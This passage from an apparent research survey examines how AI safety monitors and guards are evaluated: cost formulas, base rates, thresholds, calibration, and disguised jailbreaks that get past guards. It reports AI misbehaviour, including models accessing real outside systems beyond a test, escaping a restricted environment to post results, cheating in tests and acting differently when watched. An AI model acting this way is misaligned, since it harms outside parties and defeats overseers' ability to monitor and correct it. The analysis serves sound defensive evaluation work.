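Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 requests with each model, Pixtral and InternVL3. Pixtral gave 36 fewer harmful answers with the guard than without it, but InternVL3 gave five either way. If the guard's misses had been spread evenly across the requests, it should have let through only about one of those five. The guard and InternVL3 may fail on the same kinds of requests, but five cases are too few to establish that.

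WildGuard prevents more harm than Llama Guard 3, but it flagged 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests, while Llama Guard 3 flagged one. For Pixtral, Llama Guard 3 prevents 80% as much harm as WildGuard, and many developers would accept that in exchange for far fewer false alarms. For InternVL3, Llama Guard 3 prevents no measurable harm, so the choice is between WildGuard and no guard.

Zhang and colleagues also disguised harmful requests, for example by rewriting them as code to complete. WildGuard blocked only 28 to 30 of every 100 disguised requests, and successful attacks fell by 9 to 20 per 100, depending on the model and the disguise. At worst, only about a third of the requests it blocked would otherwise have succeeded.

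When the researchers let WildGuard read the original request behind the disguise, it blocked 98 of 100. No deployed guard could match this result, because an attacker sends only the disguised version. An evaluator could easily give a guard the original by mistake, since one widely used benchmark stores both versions side by side without marking which one the attacker sends.

### When the guarded system or the attack changes

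In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether a joint result still holds after the guarded system changes, and whether making that system safer also makes the pair safer. In their simulated car, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning did the driving, and a separate monitor used laser measurements to detect obstacles and brake in an emergency. The researchers kept the monitor fixed, saved the network at five points in its training, and tested each version on 2,400 trips with different routes, traffic and random events.

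The network first drove alone until it crashed or arrived. The same trip was then replayed with the monitor, which was allowed to brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This limit kept the comparison fair, because an early false alarm could otherwise have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard.

The table compares the second and fifth versions in streets with twice the usual number of vehicles:

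| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of those crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

After the extra training, the network crashed 26% less on its own but 18% more with the monitor. The same pattern held in the other three traffic conditions, though the increase was only about 4% in the easiest one. Averaged over all four conditions, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. Assuming that the monitor would still prevent the same share of crashes as it did with version 2 would have led to a prediction of 0.107, which is 39% too low.

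Part of the fall in the monitor's share is harmless. If a driver learns to avoid exactly the crashes that the monitor would have prevented, the monitor's success rate drops, but nobody is worse off. The total can rise only if the new version also crashes more often in ways that the monitor can't prevent, which happened here.

Terrosi and colleagues offer these numbers only as proof that the effect can occur, not that it is common. Their car crashed every few kilometres even at its best. The effect was also absent between the first and second versions, when the network improved greatly, the monitor remained about as effective, and the car became much safer. Still, the monitor would have had the same standalone score throughout on any fixed set of test scenes, so that score could not have been used to detect the effect. The researchers conclude that developers need to retest the whole system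 after every change to the network.

Attackers can also change the result, even if the developer changes nothing. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used two automated methods to attack a language model protected by a guard. With one method, 3% of the attacks succeeded, and with the other, 19% did. They also found that standalone figures become harder to combine as more safeguards are added. From separate measurements of seven safeguards, they calculated that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%.

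### The case for standalone scores

There are still good reasons to test monitors alone, the most obvious being that it takes fewer tests. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models on the same prompts, reasoning and answers, and finds, for example, that PolyGuard-8B misses 9.6% of unsafe prompts and flags 9.1% of safe ones. Testing the same 18 guards jointly with ten different language models would take 180 pairings, and a new version of any one language model would make 18 of them out of date.

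Standalone tests are also open to researchers who don't have the guarded system. Liu could run fifteen detectors on recorded tool outputs without access to anyone's agent, and speech researchers could enter ASVspoof without building a verifier. A company that sells a monitor often doesn't know which systems its customers will attach it to, and a joint score for one pairing would be of little use to most of those customers.

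Joint tests can also fail to separate good monitors from bad ones. If the guarded model resists nearly every attack, nearly every monitor will look equally useless, whereas a standalone test provides information about the monitor from every attack. InternVL3 gave harmful answers to five of the 100 plain-text requests, so only those five could show a difference between guards. Coding agents with Anthropic's latest models fell for 0.09% of the injections in the test described earlier, and at that rate 10,000 attacks would produce about nine useful cases.

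People often add a monitor in case the model's own resistance fails, but a joint score based on today's attacks barely reflects that benefit. If the operator replaced InternVL3 with Pixtral, the number of answers WildGuard prevents on the plain-text requests would rise from five to 45. WildGuard's standalone score would have been a better guide to that increase than its joint score with InternVL3. A new attack that breaks the model could have much the same effect.

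False alarm rates are probably the most reliable standalone figures. In Liu's study, Kendall's tau between the false alarm rankings on AgentDojo and τ-bench was 0.67, which means that, ignoring ties, about five in six pairs of detectors kept the same order. This makes sense because the agent's weaknesses hardly matter on a harmless task. For example, whether a detector mistakes a bank's confirmation message for an attack depends mainly on the detector and the message.

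Even so, only the ranking carried over. Prismor flagged 6.5% of clean outputs on AgentDojo but 46.2% on τ-bench. False alarm rates on ordinary prose did not predict the rates on either benchmark. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of clean outputs on AgentDojo and 66.9% on τ-bench. Two more useful figures are the false alarm rate on the deployment's own harmless inputs and the share of whole tasks that would get at least one flag. A developer can measure both by recording a few hundred ordinary tasks, without any attacks.

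Miss rates remain useful if the tester measures them at a threshold that someone would use in practice and reports them separately for each kind of attack, so that a developer can weight them as in the earlier example with two monitors. If one monitor misses fewer attacks of every kind than another and also raises fewer false alarms, it will be the better choice for almost any system, and a developer can choose it without a joint test.

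Standalone tests can also rule monitors out. In the physics experiment, DeepSeek's V4 Flash caught 97% of flawed solutions when it could read them in full, the highest rate of the eight monitors. But it flagged 94.5% of all solutions, and its confidence scores separated flawed from sound ones no better than chance, so it wouldn't be a useful monitor for any system. Similarly, a guard that can't read images can't catch requests hidden in them.

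At the other extreme, a very low miss rate is reassuring whatever the guarded system does, because the joint failure rate can't exceed the miss rate. Llama Guard 3 missed 19 of the 100 plain-text requests, so a model guarded by it could have given at most 19 harmful answers, even if it obeyed every request. The two models Zhang and colleagues tested gave five and nine.

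## Setting the costs and the base rates

To compute a joint score, someone has to decide how much each kind of error costs and estimate how often bad cases occur, because no test of the monitor or the guarded system can supply these numbers. The formula multiplies each error rate by a base rate and a cost, so only the product of the base rate and the cost affects the result, not their separate values.

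The base rate multiplied by the cost of harm is 1 if one case in 1,000 is bad and harm costs as much as 1,000 lost tasks, and also if one case in 100 is bad and harm costs as much as 100. A given monitor has the same expected cost in both deployments, apart from a 1% difference in the number of legitimate tasks, so the ranking of monitors is practically the same. Two people who disagree about the base rate and the cost of harm may therefore still agree about which monitor to use.

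### The effective prior

For a monitor that faces one kind of bad case, the part of the cost that depends on the monitor is B × H × m + T × cT × f, if the guarded system never fails at legitimate tasks. Dividing by B × H + T × cT doesn't change the ranking, and it turns the two multipliers into shares that add up to 1:

w × m + (1 − w) × f, where w = B × H / (B × H + T × cT)

Speech researchers call w the effective prior, following work by Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez in the 2000s. If the base rate were w, someone who considered all errors equally bad would rank detectors in the same order as the developer does. With one bad case in 1,000 and a harm counted as equal to 1,000 lost tasks, w is 50%. The developer should then judge the monitor as if half of all cases were bad and a miss were as bad as a false alarm.

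The formula can also account for the guarded system's susceptibility, g, if B × H × g replaces B × H and m covers only the cases in which the system would do harm. In the earlier example with two monitors, 31% of attacks would have succeeded without a monitor, which lowers w from 50% to 24%.

The full cost for voice login covers three kinds of trial, each with its own product of a cost and a base rate, so no single number can replace all three products. If the verifier is fixed, though, the ratio of C1 to C2 is enough to rank countermeasures.

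The effective prior doesn't measure how much money is at stake. A small shop and a large bank could have the same w, but only the bank might save enough to pay for running a monitor.

### The speech researchers' hypothetical bank

Kinnunen and colleagues openly made up the values for their bank. They reasoned that nobody can know how often spoofing occurs, because anyone who could detect and count every spoof would not need research on spoofing. They therefore assumed three spoof rates. They also assumed that 99% of the other callers were customers, a figure they called arbitrary but representative.

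They argued that accepting an impostor should cost more than rejecting a customer, because the bank loses money to the impostor but only annoys the customer. They took the ten-to-one ratio from NIST's evaluations, which mostly model surveillance, and didn't base it on any bank's financial records.

The asserted base rates also did not come from the test recordings. About half of the 2015 trials were spoofs and only 2.5% were targets, whereas at least 94% of the imaginary bank's callers are customers. In later work, Kinnunen and colleagues describe the base rate as subjective, meaning that it reflects what the evaluator expects in use. A test can therefore include enough spoofs to measure the error rates well, and the formula then weights those error rates using the base rates assumed for the bank.

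The choice of spoof rate largely determines how useful a countermeasure appears. At one spoof in 1,000 attempts, system B, the best of the ten, reduced the average cost on the 2015 data from 0.1709 with no countermeasure to 0.1661, or by less than 3%. On the 2017 data, S01 reduced the cost from 0.0307 to 0.0277, or by about 10%, while S02 reduced it only to 0.0305.

Kinnunen and colleagues wrote that all the countermeasures gave a "substantial boost" over having none. That is true at a spoof rate of 5%, where the best ones reduced the cost by 59% and 73%, but it is hard to defend at 0.1%. At that lower rate, the cost with System B was only 0.0001 higher than with an ideal countermeasure, yet System B reduced the cost only slightly because the verifier's own mistakes made up nearly all of it.

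The researchers used the best threshold for each countermeasure. Because a countermeasure can always be set to pass everything, none could come out worse than having no countermeasure at all. A monitor that runs at a fixed threshold may well be worse than having no monitor.

### When a monitor pays for itself

A monitor is worth having if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected cost of its false alarms. Subtracting the joint cost with the monitor from the cost without it gives the exact condition:

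the sum over all kinds k of Bk × Hk × gk × (1 − mk) > T × cT × (1 − e) × f

If running the monitor is expensive, that cost belongs on the right-hand side too.

In the earlier example, monitors A and B each stop 9,990 legitimate tasks per million cases, and 310 attacks would do harm without a monitor. B prevents 277 of these harmful outcomes, so it stops about 36 legitimate tasks for each one it prevents. Using B is therefore better than using no monitor if one harmful outcome is worse than losing about 36 legitimate tasks. A prevents about 220, so its threshold is about 45 tasks.

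At the speech researchers' ratio of ten, both monitors are worse than having no monitor. Losses without a monitor would be equivalent to 3,100 lost tasks per million cases, compared with 10,320 for B and 10,891 for A.

The break-even point is proportional to the false alarm rate and almost exactly inversely proportional to the base rate. If only one case in 100,000 were an attack, the harm from an attack would have to equal about 3,600 lost tasks for B to break even. If B also stopped 0.01% of legitimate tasks instead of 1%, the break-even point would return to 36.

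### What a false alarm costs

A lost task is a convenient unit of cost, but many false alarms cost less than one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that can work alone for days. The monitor reviews the whole run and can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. The cost is then the delay before the user notices the alert, which could be a minute or a night, plus the time the user takes to check the run. If the average false alarm cost a twentieth of a lost task, monitor B would break even at a harm cost of just 1.8 lost tasks.

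Other false alarms have worse consequences than a lost task. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database might leave the data unusable, and a flag sent to a reviewer also takes the reviewer's time.

Users may also switch off a monitor that interrupts them too often. The break-even rule doesn't capture this problem, because a user who switches the monitor off avoids its false alarms as well as losing its protection. But switching off can change which monitor is best. Suppose monitor C stops only 0.1% of legitimate tasks and prevents 150 of the 310 harmful outcomes. If 46% of users switched off B and nobody switched off C, C would prevent slightly more harm.

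OpenAI calls the first version of its safeguards "deliberately conservative" and has since tuned them to interrupt less, but it gives no false alarm rate for either version. Claude Code's action monitor, as noted earlier, has a false alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%. If one action in 10,000 is unauthorised, the monitor makes about 48 needless blocks for each unauthorised action it stops, so it is worth using if stopping that action matters more than avoiding those blocks. If one action in 1,000 is unauthorised, it makes about five needless blocks for each one it stops. Either ratio seems easy to accept when a needless block usually leads only to a retry.

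### What harm costs

The cost of harm depends first on whose losses count. In July 2026, AISI tested Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it normally did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model acted outside the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. A developer that counted only its own refunds and legal fees would leave out their losses and set the cost of harm too low.

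An average is also a poor guide to very large losses, even when it is correct. Expected cost is the same for one loss of a million tasks as for a million losses of one task each, but a company might survive only the second. The average may be impossible to determine, too. If losses ten times as large are always a tenth as likely, each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount to the average, so the result depends on the largest loss anyone thinks to include.

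A disaster can outweigh everything else in the formula. Suppose one would cost a billion lost tasks, and estimates of its chance per million cases range from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Its expected cost per million cases would be between 100,000 and 10 million lost tasks. With monitor B and a harm cost of 1,000, all the other errors add up to only 42,990, so the joint score would mostly reflect a guess about the disaster.

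Disasters are probably better left out of the average cost. The developer can instead set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster and choose the monitor with the lowest expected cost among those that keep the probability below that limit. Testing can't establish that a probability is very low, so the developer would also need other safeguards, such as denying the agent access to systems where a disaster could begin.

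### Why base rates are hard to learn

Laboratories have published some counts of misbehaviour, and the implied rates differ widely. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and no real conversation triggered one at the highest level. That is fewer than one alert in 10,000 runs, and many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. In AISI's 43 runs, the misbehaviour rate was 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. AISI was also testing hacking skills, with Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards disabled.

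The base rate also depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. The fourth was in transcripts the scan had left out. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other cases as severe. Four cases in 481 million is a rate of one in 120 million.

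Neither figure is much use for predicting future incidents. Even if the incidents were independent, a count of four would be consistent with a long-run average of anywhere between one and ten. They weren't independent, because the same outside partner had built all the tests and a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The future rate depends mainly on whether anyone makes a similar mistake.

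Counts like these include only the cases that someone found. In the wide search, Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts, 2% of the total, that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. AISI tested its cheating monitor on examples that people had identified by hand, but it still treats the cheating rates it measured in its evaluations as lower bounds.

If the monitor's error rates are known, a simple formula can correct for them. When a monitor flags a share F of all cases, the base rate is:

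(F − f) / (1 − m − f)

This works well for common behaviour but badly for rare behaviour. Suppose the true base rate is 0.1%, the monitor misses 20% of bad cases, and the developer believes the monitor's false alarm rate is 1%. If that rate is actually 1.1%, the formula gives a base rate of 0.23%, more than double the true one. If it is actually 0.9%, the formula gives a negative number.

Checking every flag by hand removes the false alarms but doesn't find the misses. Estimating how many there are requires reading a large random sample of unflagged cases. If a sample of 3,000 contains no misbehaviour, we can be 95% confident only that the rate among unflagged cases is below about one in 1,000. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic among its methods for evaluating monitors, alongside tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

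A more targeted search finds more cases for the same effort. OpenAI has models search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsened and judge whether something ChatGPT did was the cause. The conversations found this way were about twice as likely as others to contain the kind of behaviour OpenAI was looking for. This helps to discover new problems, but a base rate calculated from such a sample would be too high unless corrected for how the sample was chosen. The method would also tend to miss flattery, which users may enjoy, and anything they never notice.

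Past rates may not apply to a new model. OpenAI told one long-running model working on a benchmark to post some results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment so it could post them there. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed this kind of behaviour, and the company suspended internal use of the model while it built new tests and safeguards.

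Attackers can change the base rate on purpose. If they learned that the assistant in the earlier example resists crude attacks and sent 1,000 refined ones instead, monitor B would prevent 540 harmful outcomes and break even at a harm cost of 18.5.

A good monitor may also discourage attackers, which makes it look less useful than it is. If B0 is the base rate without the monitor and B1 is the lower rate with it, the harm prevented is H × g × (B0 − B1 × m). Suppose monitor B halves the number of attacks from 1,000 to 500 per million cases without changing the mix of attack kinds. A developer who used the observed 500 as the base rate would calculate a break-even harm cost of 72 lost tasks, but the correct figure is 34. At a harm cost of 50 lost tasks, the developer would remove a worthwhile monitor, and attacks would return to 1,000 per million cases.

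### When models recognise tests

Running the model in simulations avoids the wait for rare events, but the model may notice that it's in a simulation. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns that a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly at dangerous tasks or act more cooperatively than usual. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in the role of research assistant at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers also examined whether the models could distinguish a test from real use and whether they tended to do so. A model might be able to tell when asked, yet never consider the question while it works.

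A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable models suggests how much a model's cheating rate can depend on whether it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the models in a test environment with a tempting shortcut and sometimes added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers one environment, and it doesn't test what happens when a model works out for itself that it is being tested.

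If tests made a base rate of 0.5% look like 0.1%, monitor B would appear to need a harm cost of 36 lost tasks when about seven would be enough. Developers who rely on such tests will therefore tend to undervalue monitors.

To correct a misbehaviour rate measured in tests, we need to know how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, as well as how often the model recognises one. Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Suppose such an audit found misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts. The rate without any suspicion of a test would still be 2% if the suspicion made no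 difference, but it would be 45% if the model had behaved well in the whole 43% only because it suspected a test.

Models also make the opposite mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the real people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Excluding those runs from the base rate would discard the kind of case that caused the incident.

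The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI's December 2026 report on monitoring found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored. This would also affect measurements made during ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. The full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than expected. If a new model triggers fewer flags than the last one, it may be behaving better or the monitor may be missing more, and we can't tell which from the number of flags alone.

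### Costs as value judgements

The chosen costs bring the developer's values into the score, and some people will object to this. Simpler scores also imply a trade-off, but the people who use them seldom state it.

Plain accuracy counts every error equally. On a test set in which half the cases are bad, ranking monitors by accuracy is the same as setting the effective prior to 50%. In a deployment with one bad case in 1,000, that ranking treats one miss as being as bad as 999 false alarms. If the test set had the same base rate as the deployment, it would treat one miss as being as bad as one false alarm. The implied cost ratio therefore depends on how many bad examples someone happened to collect for the test set.

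The equal error rate has a similar problem. Raising the threshold normally causes more misses and fewer false alarms, and the threshold is best for a given w when removing one more false alarm per 100 good cases adds (1 − w) / w misses per 100 bad cases. The threshold with equal error rates is best only for a particular w, which depends on the shape of the detector's curve. When someone compares two monitors by equal error rate, each may therefore be at a threshold that suits a different w.

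More seriously, a developer could choose costs that favour its own product. Monitor B removes 86% of the expected cost if harm is weighted at 1,000 lost tasks, but only 9% if it is weighted at 40. Kinnunen and colleagues prevent this by having the evaluator fix the costs before seeing any scores. Publishing the error rates for each kind of case also helps, since readers can then apply their own costs.

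### Reporting a range of costs

Evaluators can show results for many sets of costs rather than rely on one. The table gives the expected cost per million cases, in lost tasks, for monitors A, B and C, with the lowest cost in bold.

| Cost of one harmful outcome | No monitor | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **1,550** | 10,441 | 10,155 | 1,799 |
| 10 | 3,100 | 10,891 | 10,320 | **2,599** |
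| 50 | 15,500 | 14,495 | 11,640 | **8,999** |
| 100 | 31,000 | 19,000 | **13,290** | 16,999 |
| 1,000 | 310,000 | 100,090 | **42,990** | 160,999 |

Having no monitor is best until harm is as bad as losing about 6.7 tasks. C is best from there to about 71 tasks, and B is best from about 71 to about 30,000. Above that, switching the assistant off is better than using B. A is never the best choice.

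A cost curve, which Chris Drummond and Robert Holte introduced in machine learning, plots the same comparison. The horizontal axis is the effective prior, from 0 to 100%, and the vertical axis is w × m + (1 − w) × f. Each monitor is a straight line that starts at its false alarm rate on the left and ends at its miss rate on the right. If we count only attacks that would do harm, B's line runs from 1% to 10.6% and C's from 0.1% to 51.6%. Having no monitor gives a line from 0 to 100%, and blocking everything gives one from 100% to 0. The best option at any effective prior is the one whose line is lowest there.

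Medical researchers use a related graph, the decision curve, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed in 2006 for judging predictions about patients. It shows net benefit, which for a monitor is the number of harmful outcomes prevented, minus the number of false alarms after dividing them by the cost ratio. A monitor with a net benefit below zero is worse than no monitor. At a ratio of 100, B prevents 277 harmful outcomes per million cases and stops 9,990 legitimate tasks, so its net benefit is 277 − 9,990/100, or about 177. C's is 140 and A's is 120.

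The horizontal axis of a decision curve is the lowest probability of harm at which someone would act. This can make it easier to ask people about their values. A manager who has no idea what a data leak costs may still be able to say that an agent should stop if the chance of one is at least 1%. That answer implies that a leak is as bad as 99 lost tasks.

People don't have to agree on an exact cost if the same monitor is best across the whole range they consider plausible. If every estimate for this assistant falls between 100 and 10,000 lost tasks, they should all choose monitor B. Changing the base rate only moves the result along the axis of a cost curve, because the base rate and the cost are multiplied together. A developer who is unsure about the mix of attacks needs a separate graph for each plausible mix, because changing the mix moves the lines.

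## Choosing the threshold before deployment

Most of the speech results so far are minimum costs, for which the evaluator picks the threshold using the test answers. A bank has to fix its threshold before the calls come in. The cost at that fixed threshold is the actual cost, which is always at least as high as the minimum for the same calls.

In 2020, Kinnunen and colleagues measured the difference on the ASVspoof 2019 data. They imagined two developers who agree on the bank's costs and base rates but otherwise share only the verifier's error rates. The verifier's developer picks the threshold that minimises the cost of ordinary mistakes (C0) on the development recordings. The countermeasure's developer then works out C1 and C2 and picks the threshold with the lowest joint cost on the same recordings. The table gives the normalised cost on the test recordings, first with the best countermeasure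 threshold in hindsight and then with the one chosen beforehand.

| Attacks and countermeasure | Perfect countermeasure | Minimum cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic and converted speech, T05 | 0.0304 | 0.0367 | 0.3260 |
| Synthetic and converted speech, T45 | 0.0304 | 0.0785 | 0.4989 |
| Replayed speech, T28 | 0.0628 | 0.0715 | 0.0718 |
| Replayed speech, T45 | 0.0628 | 0.0740 | 0.0769 |

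T05 removes 96% of the cost the bank would bear without a countermeasure when its threshold is ideal, but only 67% when the threshold is chosen beforehand. For T45, the figures are 92% and 50%. T05 separates genuine speech from fakes almost perfectly, so about 98% of its excess cost over a perfect countermeasure comes from a badly placed threshold. For replayed speech, the two thresholds give nearly the same results.

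Kinnunen and colleagues suggest that the variety of the attacks explains this. The replays were more alike than the synthetic and converted voices, so a threshold that suits the replays in one set of recordings is more likely to suit those in another.

### Calibration

A threshold is easier to set in advance if the scores have a fixed meaning. A monitor is calibrated if each of its scores is a likelihood ratio, so that emails with a score of 20, for example, are 20 times as common among attacks as among ordinary emails. Speech researchers usually write these ratios as logarithms. A calibrated monitor can still be useless, since one that gave every email a score of 1 would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell attacks from ordinary emails.

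With calibrated scores, the best threshold for a single detector depends only on the costs of errors and the base rates. For example, a bank might face no spoofs, know that 99% of its callers are customers, and lose ten times as much by accepting an impostor as by rejecting a customer. Its verifier should then accept any caller whose likelihood ratio in favour of being the customer is above 10 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.1.

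Kinnunen and colleagues had no such formula for the best pair of thresholds, and they left calibration of the pair as an open problem. A tandem has a second system and a third kind of trial. The best countermeasure threshold depends on how many spoofs the verifier accepts, and the best verifier threshold depends on how many spoofs the countermeasure lets through. The bank also doesn't know how well future attacks will fool the verifier. *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024) later calibrated both systems' scores together and lowered the minimum of a related joint cost by about one percentage point, but the team had no time to compare other methods.

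Developers usually calibrate a detector by using labelled data to fit a simple function that converts its raw scores into likelihood ratios. *WeDefense* (2026), which describes a toolkit for detecting fake audio, shows that much of the benefit can disappear on new data. Fitting the function on development recordings cut one detector's actual cost on those recordings from 0.741 to 0.283, but on the evaluation recordings only from 0.887 to 0.723. A stronger detector kept more of its gain, with its cost on the evaluation recordings falling from 0.417 to 0.224.

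The organisers of the fifth ASVspoof challenge encouraged teams to submit likelihood ratios for the first time, according to *ASVspoof 5* (2024). They defined an actual cost for the countermeasure-only track, but the minimum cost remained that track's main metric, so a team could still do well with scores that gave no way to choose a threshold in advance.

### Why the guarded system matters

Raising a monitor's threshold slightly adds Δm to its miss rate and takes Δf off its false alarm rate. For one kind of bad case, the adapted cost formula gives the change in expected cost as:

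B × H × g × Δm − T × cT × (1 − e) × Δf

The move is worthwhile as long as this is negative, which means Δm/Δf is below T × cT × (1 − e) / (B × H × g). Because susceptibility, g, is in the denominator, halving it doubles the number of extra misses the developer should accept for each false alarm avoided. A more resistant system therefore calls for a more permissive threshold. If the monitor's scores are calibrated likelihood ratios, the fraction is itself the threshold.

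For example, the invented email detector from the first section screens 10,000 emails, 100 of them with planted instructions. Suppose each false alarm loses one task, each instance of harm is as bad as 400 lost tasks, and the assistant would complete every ordinary task. Suppose also that the detector is no worse at catching the instructions the assistant would follow than the rest. The table gives the total loss, measured in lost tasks, with the lowest in bold.

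| Threshold | Assistant follows 60% | Assistant follows 10% | Assistant follows 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (misses 2%, false alarms 20%) | **2,460** | 2,060 | 1,996 |
| Middle (8% and 8%) | 2,712 | **1,112** | 856 |
| High (30% and 1%) | 7,299 | 1,299 | **339** |
| No detector | 24,000 | 4,000 | 800 |

Each assistant needs a different threshold. If a developer replaced the most susceptible assistant with the most resistant one without adjusting the detector, the cost would be 1,996, more than twice the cost of having no detector. Retesting the detector by itself wouldn't reveal the problem.

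If a monitor reads a system's outputs, its false alarm rate can also change with the system. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested one guardrail with two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, in a simulated chain of email agents. The guardrail flags replies worded similarly to stored emails, since a planted instruction can spread when an agent copies it. At the default threshold, it flagged 70 of Luna's 192 legitimate replies and 98 of Sol's. Sol did its job better, reproducing the source in full 47 times out of 48 when the user asked for a quotation, while Luna did so only 22 times. But this guardrail can't distinguish faithful quotations from copied instructions.

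The benefit differed as well. Of 72 planted instructions, 19 spread through Luna to two further agents, and the guardrail caught 11 of those. None spread through Sol, so in this test every flag on Sol's replies was a pure loss. (Seventy-two attacks are too few to rule out a rate of a few percent.)

Xiao then set a separate, stricter flagging threshold for each model, so that the guardrail flagged none of the 192 legitimate replies in a calibration set. On requests with new wording and records in new formats, it still flagged 7.8% of Luna's legitimate replies and 35.9% of Sol's. It now caught only one of Luna's 19 spreading instructions.

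### When the traffic changes

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, tested whether a threshold chosen for one kind of prompt, which they call a regime, still works for another. They trained detectors on prompts from three public collections. For each detector, they chose the threshold that did best on 149 validation prompts, using a measure that gives attacks and harmless prompts equal weight, and froze it. The table shows the share of prompts that four of the detectors classified correctly, averaged over three ways of splitting the training data.

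| Detector | Same sources as training | Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | Injections and harmless look-alikes | Standard injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 96% | 75% | 67% | 68% |
| DeBERTa | 95% | 76% | 75% | 67% |
| Word frequencies | 60% | 58% | 81% | 67% |
| Sentence meaning plus rules | 87% | 73% | 65% | 73% |

RoBERTa and DeBERTa are language models retrained as classifiers. In the last three columns, half of the prompts are attacks, so guessing would score 50%. The best detector is different in every column. On familiar prompts, 73% of which were attacks, the word-frequency detector did worse than flagging every prompt would have. But it came first on injections mixed with harmless prompts that use the same suspicious words.

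Some of these failures seem to come from the choice of threshold. On the standard injections, RoBERTa ranked attacks above harmless prompts more reliably than the detector based on sentence meaning did (areas under the curve of 0.84 and 0.80), but it classified fewer prompts correctly. Akinrele and Gowda suspect poor calibration but didn't measure it.

Choosing a better threshold won't fix every detector, though. LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner, caught 33% of the standard injections at a 5% false alarm rate, but only 0.3% when the harmless prompts resembled injections. Akinrele and Gowda read these rates off the test curves, so the rates already reflect a threshold chosen using the test labels.

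Harmless prompts from ordinary users can trigger more false alarms than a threshold was set to allow. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal signals. They set thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a tidy collection of written instructions. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, one detector, MTK, had false alarm rates between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it was attached to. Calibrating on the same number of real prompts lowered the false alarm rate, so the small sample wasn't the main problem.

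Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought MTK's false alarm rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but MTK then missed more attacks. With Llama 2, average detection across twelve families of jailbreaks fell from 96.5% to 57%. Detection can depend heavily on the exact threshold. In one family, which adds specially chosen text to the end of a request, MTK caught 11.4% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, a difference of 11 false alarms per 500 harmless prompts.

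Whether those 11 false alarms are worth it depends on the guarded system. If every attack from this family would succeed, and each success is as bad as losing 1,000 tasks, the lower threshold is worth using once about one case in 40,000 is such an attack. If the model resists 99% of these attacks, they have to be a hundred times as common to justify the lower threshold.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

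Risk control is a way of choosing a threshold that keeps an error rate below a set limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to monitors that score a model's output as it appears and raise an alarm the first time the safety score falls below the threshold. An alarm at any step counts as an alarm for the whole output, so the limit accounts for false alarms building up over a long run.

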